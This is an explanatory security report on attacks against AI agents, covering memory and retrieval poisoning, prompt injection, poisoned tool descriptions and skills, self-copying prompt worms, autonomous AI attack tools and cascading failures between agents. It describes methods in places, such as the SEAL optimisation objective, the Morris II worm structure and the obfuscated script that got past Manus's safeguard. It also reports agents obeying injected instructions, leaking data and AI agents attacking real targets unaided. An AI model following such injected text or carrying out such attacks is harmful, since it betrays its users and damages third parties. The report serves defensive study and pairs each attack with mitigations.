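Controlling who can add documents works best for a company's own retrieval store. AgentPoison requires write access, so allowing only named staff to file documents would stop most outsiders. It would not stop an insider, or an outsider whose document a member of staff files in good faith. It also does little to protect memory, because the agent itself writes the entries. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that agents designed to save and fetch memories more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover memory poisoning. Saving less is therefore a defence, though it makes the agent somewhat less useful.

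Filters that inspect the text have done poorly. Zou and colleagues found that their planted passages were about as predictable as genuine ones, so a perplexity filter strict enough to catch them would also discard much genuine text. Removing exact duplicates made no difference because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that simple deduplication would defeat an earlier web-based attack, which needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times. But an attacker could presumably vary the wording there too.

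Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a filter against MINJA. With a prompt written for the health-records attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious questions on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of the 135 sent to the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III.

MINJA depends on users sharing a memory, and restricting who can write to it can remove that condition. If each employee's agent has its own memory, one employee's questions cannot plant records in another's. An attacker could still hijack another employee's account, as Dong and colleagues point out, but that is much harder than asking a question. With separate memories, however, staff no longer benefit from each other's records, and an employee whose own agent reads a malicious email is still unprotected.

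Expiry limits how long a poisoned entry can do harm, but an attacker can plant one shortly before the victim uses the agent. Copying an entry may also restart its expiry period, because each new copy has a later date. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues combined expiry with a trust score for each entry. When GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, and stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one a perfect score. A simulated filter at retrieval then removed none of them.

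Comparing sources helps only if the sources are independent. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever fetch 50 passages instead of five, genuine passages greatly outnumbered the five planted ones, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Another defence is to answer the question from each passage separately and then combine the answers. Chen and colleagues argue that AgentPoison would defeat this, because its trigger often ensures that every fetched record is poisoned. In the grease example, four planted passages would also outweigh the maintenance sheet. The comparison should therefore take account of where passages come from, so that four texts from one seller count as one.

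Facts that could cause serious harm if wrong are better checked against a record that neither the agent nor an outsider can change. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues propose using a fixed database to check any claim that a patient's data has moved, before the agent saves that claim. The purchasing agent could likewise rely on memory for a supplier's usual delivery time but take the bank account number only from the accounts system.

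## Which software flaws let attackers take over an agent?

Most of an agent is ordinary software, with the kinds of flaws that software has had for decades. EchoLeak combined such flaws with a prompt injection. Other attacks depend little on the model. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* quotes the researcher who found several holes in OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. He advises people to secure an agent's infrastructure like any other internet service, by requiring a login, keeping the controls off the public network and limiting what the agent can reach.

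### Text that becomes running code

Agents often write and run short programs, for instance to convert a file or analyse a spreadsheet. An attacker can exploit this ability if text that the agent should only read runs as a program.

Salt Labs, a security research team, found a way to take over Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers first sent an email containing hidden instructions. Manus warned the user, but the researchers concluded that it had already started to follow the instructions when a safeguard stopped it. They then looked for text that the safeguard would not recognise in time. They succeeded with JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, written with only a few different characters so that it looked like a long string of punctuation. Manus apparently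 tried to decode the string to display the email, and in doing so it ran the program on a server before warning the user.

The attacker needed only to email someone who had connected Manus to Gmail. The researchers used a harmless program, so their test showed that a stranger's code could run but not how much a thief could have taken. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works. TechRadar reports no criminal use of it.

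An earlier attack on Manus combined a prompt injection with an exposed server. The agent's computer ran a code editor that anyone on the internet could reach with the right address and password. *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how injected text led the agent to send both to an attacker's website. The attacker could then log in and control the whole machine, including any documents and passwords on it. Taking the editor off the public internet would have blocked this attack even if the agent had still followed the injected text.

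A missing check can also give an injection far more power than it should have. AgenticMail is a program that gives agents their own email addresses. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-57495*, named after the flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue, explains that an email from any outsider could make AgenticMail resume its owner's session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AgenticMail copied the email's sender, subject and preview text into the prompt and resumed the session with permission checks switched off, so the agent could run commands and edit files. Two parts of the program did not check that such emails came from the owner, although another part already did so. Updated versions of the four affected packages are available.

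### Servers that trust whoever can connect

AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft Research tool for building agents, ran a service on the user's computer that accepted connections from that computer without a login. An outsider couldn't connect directly, but if a browsing agent on the same computer opened a malicious web page, the page's requests would come from that computer and be accepted. According to OffSeq's *AutoJack*, the service also ran commands taken straight from those requests, so one page could give an attacker control of the computer. The flaw affected two pre-release versions but not the stable one, which probably kept the number of exposed users small. The developers had added a fix to the public source code but had not yet released a version that included it.

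A better-documented case is a path traversal flaw in MONAI Label, server software that researchers use to annotate medical images and train AI models on them. MONAI Label is not an agent, but agent servers can have the same flaw. Suppose the purchasing agent's harness saves each attachment in an invoices folder under the supplier's file name. An attacker could include characters in the name that refer to the parent folder, making the harness save the file somewhere else, perhaps over part of the harness itself.

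MONAI Label combined names and folders in this way without checking where the file would end up. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the server also required no login by default, so anyone who could reach it over the network could write files to it. In September 2026, attackers used the flaw against a university in East Asia. They planted a file that the Python programming language runs automatically at startup, then used the server's training feature to start Python. This gave them root access, which is full control of the machine. Amazon, which investigated the attack, believes the attackers broke into a second university the same way but has not confirmed it.

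The flaw, CVE-2026-133968, has a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10. On 19 October, the developers added a fix to the public source code that makes the server check that every upload stays inside the approved folders. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that the developers published a security advisory on 18 November and released the corrected version, 0.8.6, on 22 November. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November.

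The developers also advise running the server under an account with few privileges. A program can write only where its account can, so a restricted account would have limited what the attackers gained even without the fix.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker publishes a tool whose description manipulates the model's choice of tools. Someone has to install the tool, but the model then reads its description during every task, even if it never calls the tool.

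*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works during long tasks. The malicious tool was disguised as a translator, and its description told the model to call it whenever a garbled string appeared in retrieved text. The researchers placed the string at different points in a 20-step task and found that the instruction soon lost its effect. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, ignored it from the start, while a version about ten times larger sometimes followed it in the early steps and almost never did later.

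The researchers suspected that the small model was not mentioning the string in its reasoning, so they started that reasoning with the words "Given the corrupted text". The model then called the malicious tool at least about 90% of the time, wherever the string appeared.

A real attacker can't write the model's reasoning. The SEAL attack therefore uses gradient search to find a string that makes the model write such a phrase itself. If the phrase has the tokens *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the search minimises

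−(ln P(*p*₁) + … + ln P(*p*ₘ)) + *λ* × ln(perplexity of the string)

The first part falls as the model becomes more likely to write the phrase, and the second penalises strings that look unnatural. The program repeats the search for many simulated tasks and merges the results into one string. In one version of the attack, the attacker plants the string in a source the agent will read. In the other, the string is part of the tool's description, which presents the tool as a way to resolve contradictions, so the attacker controls only the tool.

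Zhou and colleagues tested these attacks in seven scenarios. The table combines their results from 52 test runs per attack on each model.

| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B calls the tool | Llama-3.1-8B calls the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain instruction in the description | 4 runs (8%) | 38 runs (73%) |
| SEAL, string planted in a source | 39 runs (75%) | 47 runs (90%) |
| SEAL, string in the description | 41 runs (79%) | 40 runs (77%) |

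The optimised string made a large difference on Qwen. On Llama, the plain instruction already worked most of the time, and the description-only version of SEAL did hardly any better. Both models are small and old, but Zhou and colleagues report that the planted strings also worked on newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5. A run counted as a success if the agent called the malicious tool at the right moment. The tool would then receive whatever data the agent passed to it, but the experiment did not measure any resulting harm.

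These are laboratory results. No software update removes the weakness, because the model is using the tool's description as intended. A company can read descriptions before it approves a tool, but the NSA warned that an MCP server may be able to change what it offers after approval.

### Malicious skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular kind of work, such as making presentations. The agent sees a short description of each installed skill and opens the full instructions when they seem relevant to a task. Many skills come from strangers through online marketplaces.

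Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that a skill consists entirely of instructions, so a defence that separates instructions from data doesn't help. The agent has to work out which instructions are harmful. In one of their examples, a presentation skill tells the agent to back up every edited file to a central server. That would be sensible if the company ran the server, but it belongs to an attacker.

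Researchers added harmful instructions to 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks to make 202 tests. Some instructions were plainly destructive, such as one to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. In a single run, models carried out between 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the plainly destructive instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 15.9%, although only 0.5% of attacks against it had succeeded in the public competition on indirect injection. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the gap is consistent with models following instructions in skill files more readily than those in web pages or emails.

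The other lines were ambiguous, like the backup example. Models followed 41% to 79% of these when their instructions didn't settle whether the action was allowed. The researchers then added a company policy that either forbade or approved the action. The table shows how often, on average, three of the models carried it out.

| Company policy | Line in the skill's instructions | Line also in the skill's description |
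| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action approved | 43.1% | 50.1% |

Forbidding the action helped, but the models still took it about a quarter of the time. Approving it did not make them more willing, so the policy prevented some useful work without reliably preventing harm. Ambiguous attacks succeeded more often when attackers put the harmful code in a script (71.8%) than when they used written instructions (53.8%), often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

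Language models that screened the skills before installation caught most of the altered ones and passed between 88% and 99% of the clean ones. Most of these models also rejected skills whose unusual steps the company had explicitly approved. All the models tested date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the attacks were simple, and Schmotz and colleagues expect a real attacker who tailored the text to one agent to succeed more often. They recommend treating every skill as untrusted code and giving it only the access it needs.

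### Settings files that run commands

Coding agents read settings from files in the project folder, and some of those settings can start other programs. Anyone who can edit these files can therefore run commands on the computer of the next person to open the project, without the model making any decision.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes real attacks that used this method against cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Google suspects a North Korean group that it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. As Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* explains, the attackers posed as recruiters and invited employees to fake online meetings, where they persuaded them to run "diagnostic" scripts. Once inside, they altered the Claude Code settings files in the companies' internal projects. Whenever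 a developer then started Claude Code, it downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. (This is a backdoor in the older sense of a program that lets an intruder into a computer, not a behaviour hidden in a model.)

The attackers needed access to the company's code before they could change the settings, so the method helped them spread and stay inside rather than break in. They also named their stolen-access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, which would have made them look routine in a company that used it. Claude Code was following its settings, so there may be no bug for Anthropic to patch. A company can protect itself by reviewing changes to the settings files as carefully as changes to its own programs, and by limiting who can make them.

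Opening a project is sometimes enough to let an attacker take over a coding agent. Coding agents routinely run git, a program that tracks changes to code, when they start. *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (Blake, 2026) describes GitSpawn, an exploit that uses these startup checks to run an attacker's code with all the user's privileges. It affects many coding agents because they share this startup behavior.

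### Compromised packages and stolen keys

Programmers build agents largely from packages, reusable code they download from public collections. An attacker who alters a popular package reaches everyone who installs the new version.

Google reported in September 2026 that a criminal group it calls UNC6780 had done this on a large scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes how the group's malware stole access tokens from the memory of machines that developers use to build and publish software. With a real publisher's token, the group could release altered packages that passed the automated trust checks of AI coding tools. The malware also hid files in the folders that coding assistants use for their own work, where developers rarely look. It collected passwords and keys for AI services, which the group sold to other criminals.

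A single patch can't fix a theft of this kind, because the owners have to withdraw the altered packages and cancel the stolen tokens, and everyone who installed a bad version has to check for other damage. The group's malware is now public, so Google expects others to copy the method. Google also suggests that developers who work faster with AI assistants probably check outside packages less carefully.

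Stolen keys are valuable partly because running advanced models is expensive. Thieves use a victim's cloud account to run models at the victim's expense, a crime that security companies call LLMjacking. Help Net Security reports that in some cases Google's incident response team handled in 2026, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst case reached $1 million in total. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account with a single exposed access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The intruder then switched on the account's AI services and applied for more computing power.

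Attackers are increasingly automating credential theft. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that one attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. Google also found a server that organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets and tested whether they still worked. Cancelling a stolen key immediately stops further misuse, but the owner must first know about the theft.

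### Why patches and sandboxes help

A secure version of MONAI Label must combine the folder and the file name, then refuse to write unless the result is inside an approved folder. Ordinary code can test that condition for every possible name, so if the code is correct, an attacker will fail no matter how many names they try. Nobody can write an equivalent test for whether an email contains an instruction that the model should ignore, so training against prompt injection can only make attacks less likely to succeed.

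The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about two weeks trying to steal cloud keys from Perplexity, an AI search company, at one point sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Among other methods, the agent tried to make Perplexity's link-fetching feature open an internal address that gives out keys. When this was blocked, it wrote the address in other number formats, hid it behind redirects and used a web domain that switched to the internal address after the first check. According to Perplexity, every attempt failed because its software checked the real destination at the moment of connecting. The same attacker reportedly obtained cloud keys from two other companies.

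A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without access to the rest of a system. It limits the damage when a software flaw or a misled model runs code that should not have run. In the Manus attack, for example, the damage depended on what the agent's server contained and could connect to.

Sandboxes work less well against misuse of tools the agent is allowed to use. The manufacturer could run the purchasing agent's programs in a sandbox that can't reach the warehouse database, but the agent would still need to file payment requests. A hijacked model could file a false request without escaping the sandbox.

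Patches protect only users who can get and install them. The developers of OpenHands, a coding agent, acknowledged a report that text on a website could give an attacker complete control of the agent's computer, but they did not answer a later enquiry. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* (2025) disclosed the flaw so that users could protect themselves, more than 140 days after the private report.

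### From patch to exploit

Attackers can also compare the code before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. This used to take skilled people, but language models are well suited to it. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that the attacker has only a small set of material to study, such as two versions of the code, the release notes and published research. Looking for an unknown flaw requires a much wider search.

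In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen criminals attack real targets with a fully autonomous system, but its November report says it now has. On an exposed server, Google found a program called exploit_agent that connects to several language models, compares versions of popular web applications when patches come out, writes an exploit and launches it without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many organisations were affected, or establish that an exploit written by the program led to the data theft. The find is good evidence that someone built an automated system to attack real targets, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

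In Google's wider figures, the numbers of disclosed flaws and of exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits, which attack a flaw before any patch exists, averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. None of these totals separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and the zero-day count can't measure how quickly attackers turn patches into exploits, because a zero-day has no patch to study. Google also sells AI tools for defence, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that human defenders are too slow.

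TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes two flaws in PaperCut, a print server, that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Four days after the flaws were disclosed in August, an attacker began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker had probably used AI tools to write and test the exploits.

The attackers behind the MONAI Label break-in also used AI agents, in their case to find a new flaw. They ran Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). A person chose the targets and set the goal, and the agents chose the methods. The agents took about 11 minutes to go from exploring the server's functions to writing files on it, and gained full control in a later session. But Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in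 real-world attacks* (2026) reports that the same agents spent about 16 hours failing to break into a database at one university. They also tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations elsewhere without success.

Google describes such tools as fast but noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect for now. It expects more sophisticated autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After PHP, a programming language used on many websites, received two patches in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, and defenders had to spend time checking them.

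Tools that compare code automatically make it more dangerous to release a fix slowly. The MONAI Label fix was in the public source code for 34 days before users could install a corrected version, so anyone watching the project could have learned about the flaw before most users could remove it.

The same arithmetic applies to a company's own update schedule. Suppose the manufacturer installs updates every 30 days, and a patch comes out on a random day in that cycle. If attacks begin four days after the patch's release, as they did with PaperCut, the manufacturer has about a 13% chance (4 ÷ 30) of having installed it in time. With weekly updates, the chance rises to about 57% (4 ÷ 7). Factories and power plants often go much longer between equipment updates.

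## Why does the damage grow as agents are connected to more systems?

The damage an attacker can do with a hijacked agent depends mainly on what the agent is connected to, regardless of how the attacker took it over. An agent that only drafts replies for a clerk to check can do little harm. The manufacturer's purchasing agent can place orders and request payments, so an attacker who controls it can do the same. Five factors determine how large the loss is.

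| Factor | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent may do | Look up stock | File payment requests |
| How much outside content it reads | 50 emails a day from known suppliers | 50,000 emails a day from anyone |
| How fast it acts | One batch of orders each morning | An order within seconds, day and night |
| Whether its actions can be undone | An order the supplier will cancel | A confidential contract sent to a rival |
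| Who relies on its output | A clerk who reads its reports | Other agents that act on its reports at once |

The joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate says that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. It also warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. People may therefore notice an action too late to undo it. For example, if a supplier accepts cancellations only within a day, an order that nobody notices for a week can't be cancelled.

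### Expected hijacks and expected losses

Suppose that an attacker hijacks an agent once for every 10,000 items it reads. This invented rate combines how many items contain an attack with how often an attack works. It would result, for example, if one item in 500 were malicious and 5% of malicious items succeeded. The expected number of hijacks per day is then

- 50 items a day: 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005
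- 50,000 items a day: 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5

At the same rate per item, one agent is hijacked about once every 200 days and the other five times a day. The expected daily loss also depends on how much a single hijack can cost. The table uses the maximum cost for every hijack.

| Most that one hijack can cost | 50 items a day | 50,000 items a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $0.50 | $500 |
| $5,000 | $25 | $25,000 |
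| $100,000 | $500 | $500,000 |

An agent that reads 50,000 items with a $100 limit has the same expected loss as one that reads 50 items with a $100,000 limit, but the company using the second agent would lose nothing for months and then $100,000 at once.

Because the two quantities multiply, the risk can grow faster than the number of connections. If the manufacturer gives its agent access to ten times as much mail and lets it spend ten times as much, the expected loss rises a hundredfold.

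This calculation is too optimistic for a valuable target. It assumes a constant hijack rate, but an attacker who learns that an agent can pay $100,000 has a reason to send it more malicious emails. It also assumes the limit covers the whole hijack, but companies often set limits per payment. A hijacked agent that files one $500 request a minute would request $240,000 in eight hours. The loss from leaked information is even harder to estimate, because no setting caps the value of a contract.

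### How a minor tool inherits the agent's access

In a hypothetical example from the five-country guidance, an attacker misused a procurement agent through a low-risk tool. The agent had become dangerous because the organisation gave it broad access for convenience and reviewed its permissions only at first deployment, and because other agents gradually came to rely on its outputs and trust its actions.

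Suppose a tool only converts currencies. It has no password for the accounts system, so its permissions look harmless. But its output enters the agent's context, where false text can lead the agent to request a payment using its own credential. The accounts system confirms that the agent may request payments, but it cannot detect that the request originated with the currency converter. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, because the system checks who is making the request but not on whose behalf. Every tool that can influence the agent therefore needs as much protection as the most sensitive system the agent can reach.

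Damage can also spread through trust between agents. In another scenario from the guidance, an agent sorts customer support tickets using a scheduling component from an outside supplier. The agent checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps reusing the result. An attacker who compromises the scheduler can therefore use account functions that should need fresh approval each time, and then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but each step uses an ordinary weakness.

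### The lethal trifecta

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous in combination than separately. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The purchasing agent has all three, because it can look up a rival's price quotes, read emails from strangers and send replies. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image address that the victim's chat window loaded automatically.

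Removing any one of these capabilities prevents this kind of theft. But a company can easily give an agent all of them without noticing, for instance by connecting the contract archive in March, a public mailbox in May and a web browser in July. Each addition might pass review on its own.

The capabilities can also be split between agents, so checking each agent separately can miss the danger. Willison cites a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The researchers hid instructions in tiny print on a web page that looked like a technical guide. The main agent read the page, gathered passwords and code from the user's files, and had a second agent, which operated a browser, send them to a malicious site.

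The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An agent can pay a false invoice without access to private data, and it can delete files without a connection to the outside. Removing one of the three capabilities therefore addresses data theft but not fraud or sabotage.

### From one injection to a longer attack

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that prompt injection has become a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security engineers use to describe conventional intrusions.

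1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. **Privilege escalation.** The text persuades the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid, which is usually called jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The model, following the text, finds out which files, tools and other agents it can reach. In a conventional intrusion, the attacker does this before breaking in.
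4. **Persistence.** The text survives in the agent's memory or in a document that the agent will fetch again.
5. **Command and control.** The agent repeatedly collects new instructions from a place the attacker controls, so the attacker can change the goal later. In a 2024 demonstration, a note planted in ChatGPT's memory made it fetch commands from a page on GitHub.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack reaches other applications, users or agents.
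7. **Actions on objective.** The agent steals data, moves money or runs the attacker's code.

Attackers can skip or merge stages. One attack on Google Assistant started with a calendar invitation, which stayed in the calendar until the assistant fetched it. Hidden text in the invitation delayed the harmful step until the user later sent an innocent message. The assistant then used its permissions to operate smart home devices and applications such as the video-call program Zoom.

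Brodt and colleagues mapped 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 onto these stages. Lateral movement appeared in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case covered more than five stages, and 21 or 22 covered at least four (the paper's totals differ). The researchers chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so the trend is good evidence that longer attacks have become possible, but not that criminals commonly use them.

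### Prompts that copy themselves

One injection can harm many victims through lateral movement, which means spreading from one system to another. A malicious prompt can spread like a worm, which is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next, if it makes each agent pass it on.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built the best-known early example and named it Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. Its text has a jailbreak *j*, an instruction *r* to repeat the text, and an instruction *m* to do something harmful. A model that obeys produces

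model(*j* + *r* + *m*) → *j* + *r* + *m* + *p*

where *p* is the harmful result, in this case private details from the user's other emails. The output contains the whole attack, so it can infect the next reader. An email assistant stores the malicious message, retrieves it while drafting another email, and copies it into the draft. The recipient's assistant stores that email in turn.

The researchers tested this on an assistant they had written, using 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, a former energy company. When the assistant wrote replies or expanded a user's text with 20 emails in the context, retrieval, copying and data theft all succeeded in about 20% of drafts. In a separate test that assumed successful retrieval, more than 90% of copies survived up to the eleventh assistant, and 40% to 80% reached the twentieth.

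The 20% figure depends on very small mailboxes. Each held 101 emails including the malicious one, and the assistant read 20 of them for every draft, about a fifth of the mailbox. In a mailbox of 20,000 emails, 20 would be 0.1%, and the malicious message would need to match the subject closely to be among them. Morris II also sent the stolen details to the victim's correspondents rather than to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the study shows such a worm is feasible but does not report one spreading on public email systems.

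Later experiments used real agent software. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. The infected agent sent messages that led another agent to add the attack to the configuration file that OpenClaw reads whenever it starts. A trial counted as successful only if the new victim saved the attack, carried out its harmful command after a restart and then passed it on during ordinary conversation. The infected agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight messages.

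| How the attack reached the next agent | Success across five models |
| --- | --- |
| A link to a web page | 51% |
| A malicious skill | 82% |
| Text sent directly in a message | 55% |

The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% on Kimi K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax-M2.5. Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of up to five steps. Attacks sent as links got through an average of 4.1 steps, and those sent as skills 4.8, because every agent received the same file. Attacks that agents had to write out again averaged 3.0 steps. Their wording weakened as agents passed them on, so that an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but hardly any of the public configurations the researchers examined used it.

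*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also reports a worm that crosses between different agent products by way of saved files, with no human involvement.

Results are less alarming when agents have to adopt an idea rather than install a file. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent was told to spread an ideology and could only send messages. They counted another agent as infected if its final memory file clearly advocated the ideology. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen 3.5 model and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more widely.

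Few agents adopted the ideology when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest. Adding a short warning about such ideas to the agents' instructions almost entirely prevented infection. Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, call the risk real but currently limited. They tested persuasion, so their results don't contradict the higher rates for malicious skills.

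### When a weaker agent reads for a stronger one

Connections can help an attack even if it doesn't copy itself. Agents often hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which commonly run on cheaper models. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They planted forged records among genuine ones and asked 180 questions about fictional events. Each forgery was visibly flawed, because it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference number that every genuine record had. The table shows how many questions each arrangement answered wrongly because of the forgery.

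| Product and forgery | Strong agent alone | Weak agent alone | Strong agent using weak one | Strong agent using equal one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did little harm when both agents were equally capable. Delegating to a weaker agent did more harm, partly because its summaries left things out. In the test with combined forgeries, the strong agent noticed the missing reference number in all 180 cases when it read the files itself. The weaker agent's summary mentioned the problem in only 96, so the strong agent often had no reason to be suspicious. The strong agent also made about half as many tool calls when it delegated, which suggests that it checked less, but the experiment can't separate the effect of less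 checking from the effect of incomplete summaries.

A weak agent matters most when it reads forgeries that a strong agent would catch. Wang and Mannby conclude that the weakest agent determines the safety of the whole system, but this is too general, because in their own results a plain notice of correction misled the strong Codex agent in 172 of 180 cases without any sub-agent. Explicit injected commands failed in every arrangement they tried, and forged records failed in a code repository, where an agent could easily check the facts. For the purchasing agent, the practical risk is a cheap sub-agent that summarises supplier documents and omits the detail that would have exposed a fake.

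### When everyone depends on the same models

Many companies build agents on a few models, and the public competition showed that one attack can work on several of them. In the tests on OpenClaw, the malicious skill succeeded between 87% and 91% of the time on four of the five models, which came from four different developers. Using a variety of models would have done little to stop that attack, though it would have helped against the spread of an ideology.

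Shared weaknesses also undermine backup checks. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts one in 100 fraudulent emails, and a second agent that reviews its payments has the same error rate. If their errors are independent, one in 10,000 fraudulent emails gets past both. But if they run on the same model and the same wording misleads both, about one in 100 gets past both, so the second agent adds almost no protection.

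The truth probably lies between these extremes. Wang and Mannby compared the questions a weak model got wrong on its own with those a system got wrong when using that model as a sub-agent. For the combined forgeries in Claude Code, the two sets overlapped on 57 questions, almost exactly the 56.7 expected by chance. For Codex, they overlapped on 20, compared with 14.2 expected by chance. The same model can therefore be similarly vulnerable in two places without failing on the same inputs. However, these were standard forgeries, and an attacker could test an email repeatedly to look for wording that works every time.

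Depending on a few suppliers also has an advantage. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability on its own servers for all its customers, whereas thousands of separately built assistants would each have needed a fix.

### How far could an attack spread?

Experiments have shown self-copying attacks passing through 20 simulated email assistants and through five copies of a real agent product. Claims about outbreaks across thousands of agents rest on reasoning from such results. The usual reasoning borrows from the study of epidemics:

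*R* = number of agents each infected agent reaches × chance of infecting each one

Infections tend to multiply if *R* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent meets five others in every round of interaction. With the measured success rates, *R* is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for the most vulnerable model and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for the least. They projected that even with the least vulnerable model, about 95% of 40,000 agents would be infected if owners cleaned up 5% of infections per round.

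The success rates in that projection were measured, but the five contacts and the even mixing of agents are assumptions. If an infected agent reached only one new agent before its owner removed the attack, *R* would be 0.84 at most. An outbreak would then infect an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.84), or about six agents, including the first. Nobody has measured how many strangers' agents a typical business agent talks to, and the purchasing agent may talk to none.

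The five-country guidance describes a different kind of cascade, in which a small fault makes agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until they run out of computing resources. Some then invent results that others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool that compromises its neighbours. This sequence is plausible, but no experiment covers all of it. Wang and Mannby support one step with simulations in which five models that combined other agents' work repeated a corrupted agent's error in 751 of 757 trials.

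*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of AI trading agents, calls cascades the least-studied part of agent security. One of its precedents is Knight Capital, a trading firm harmed by its own faulty software with no attacker involved. Such cases show that automated systems can fail quickly, but not how likely a hijacked language-model agent is to cause a similar failure.

In smaller tests, attacks often fade. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) set up a group chat in which one agent revealed a secret after an injection, but the other two did not repeat it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted an infection model to records of real attacks on agent teams, and the model reproduced the broad shape of the attacks' spread. This supports using such models for small teams but not for whole industries.

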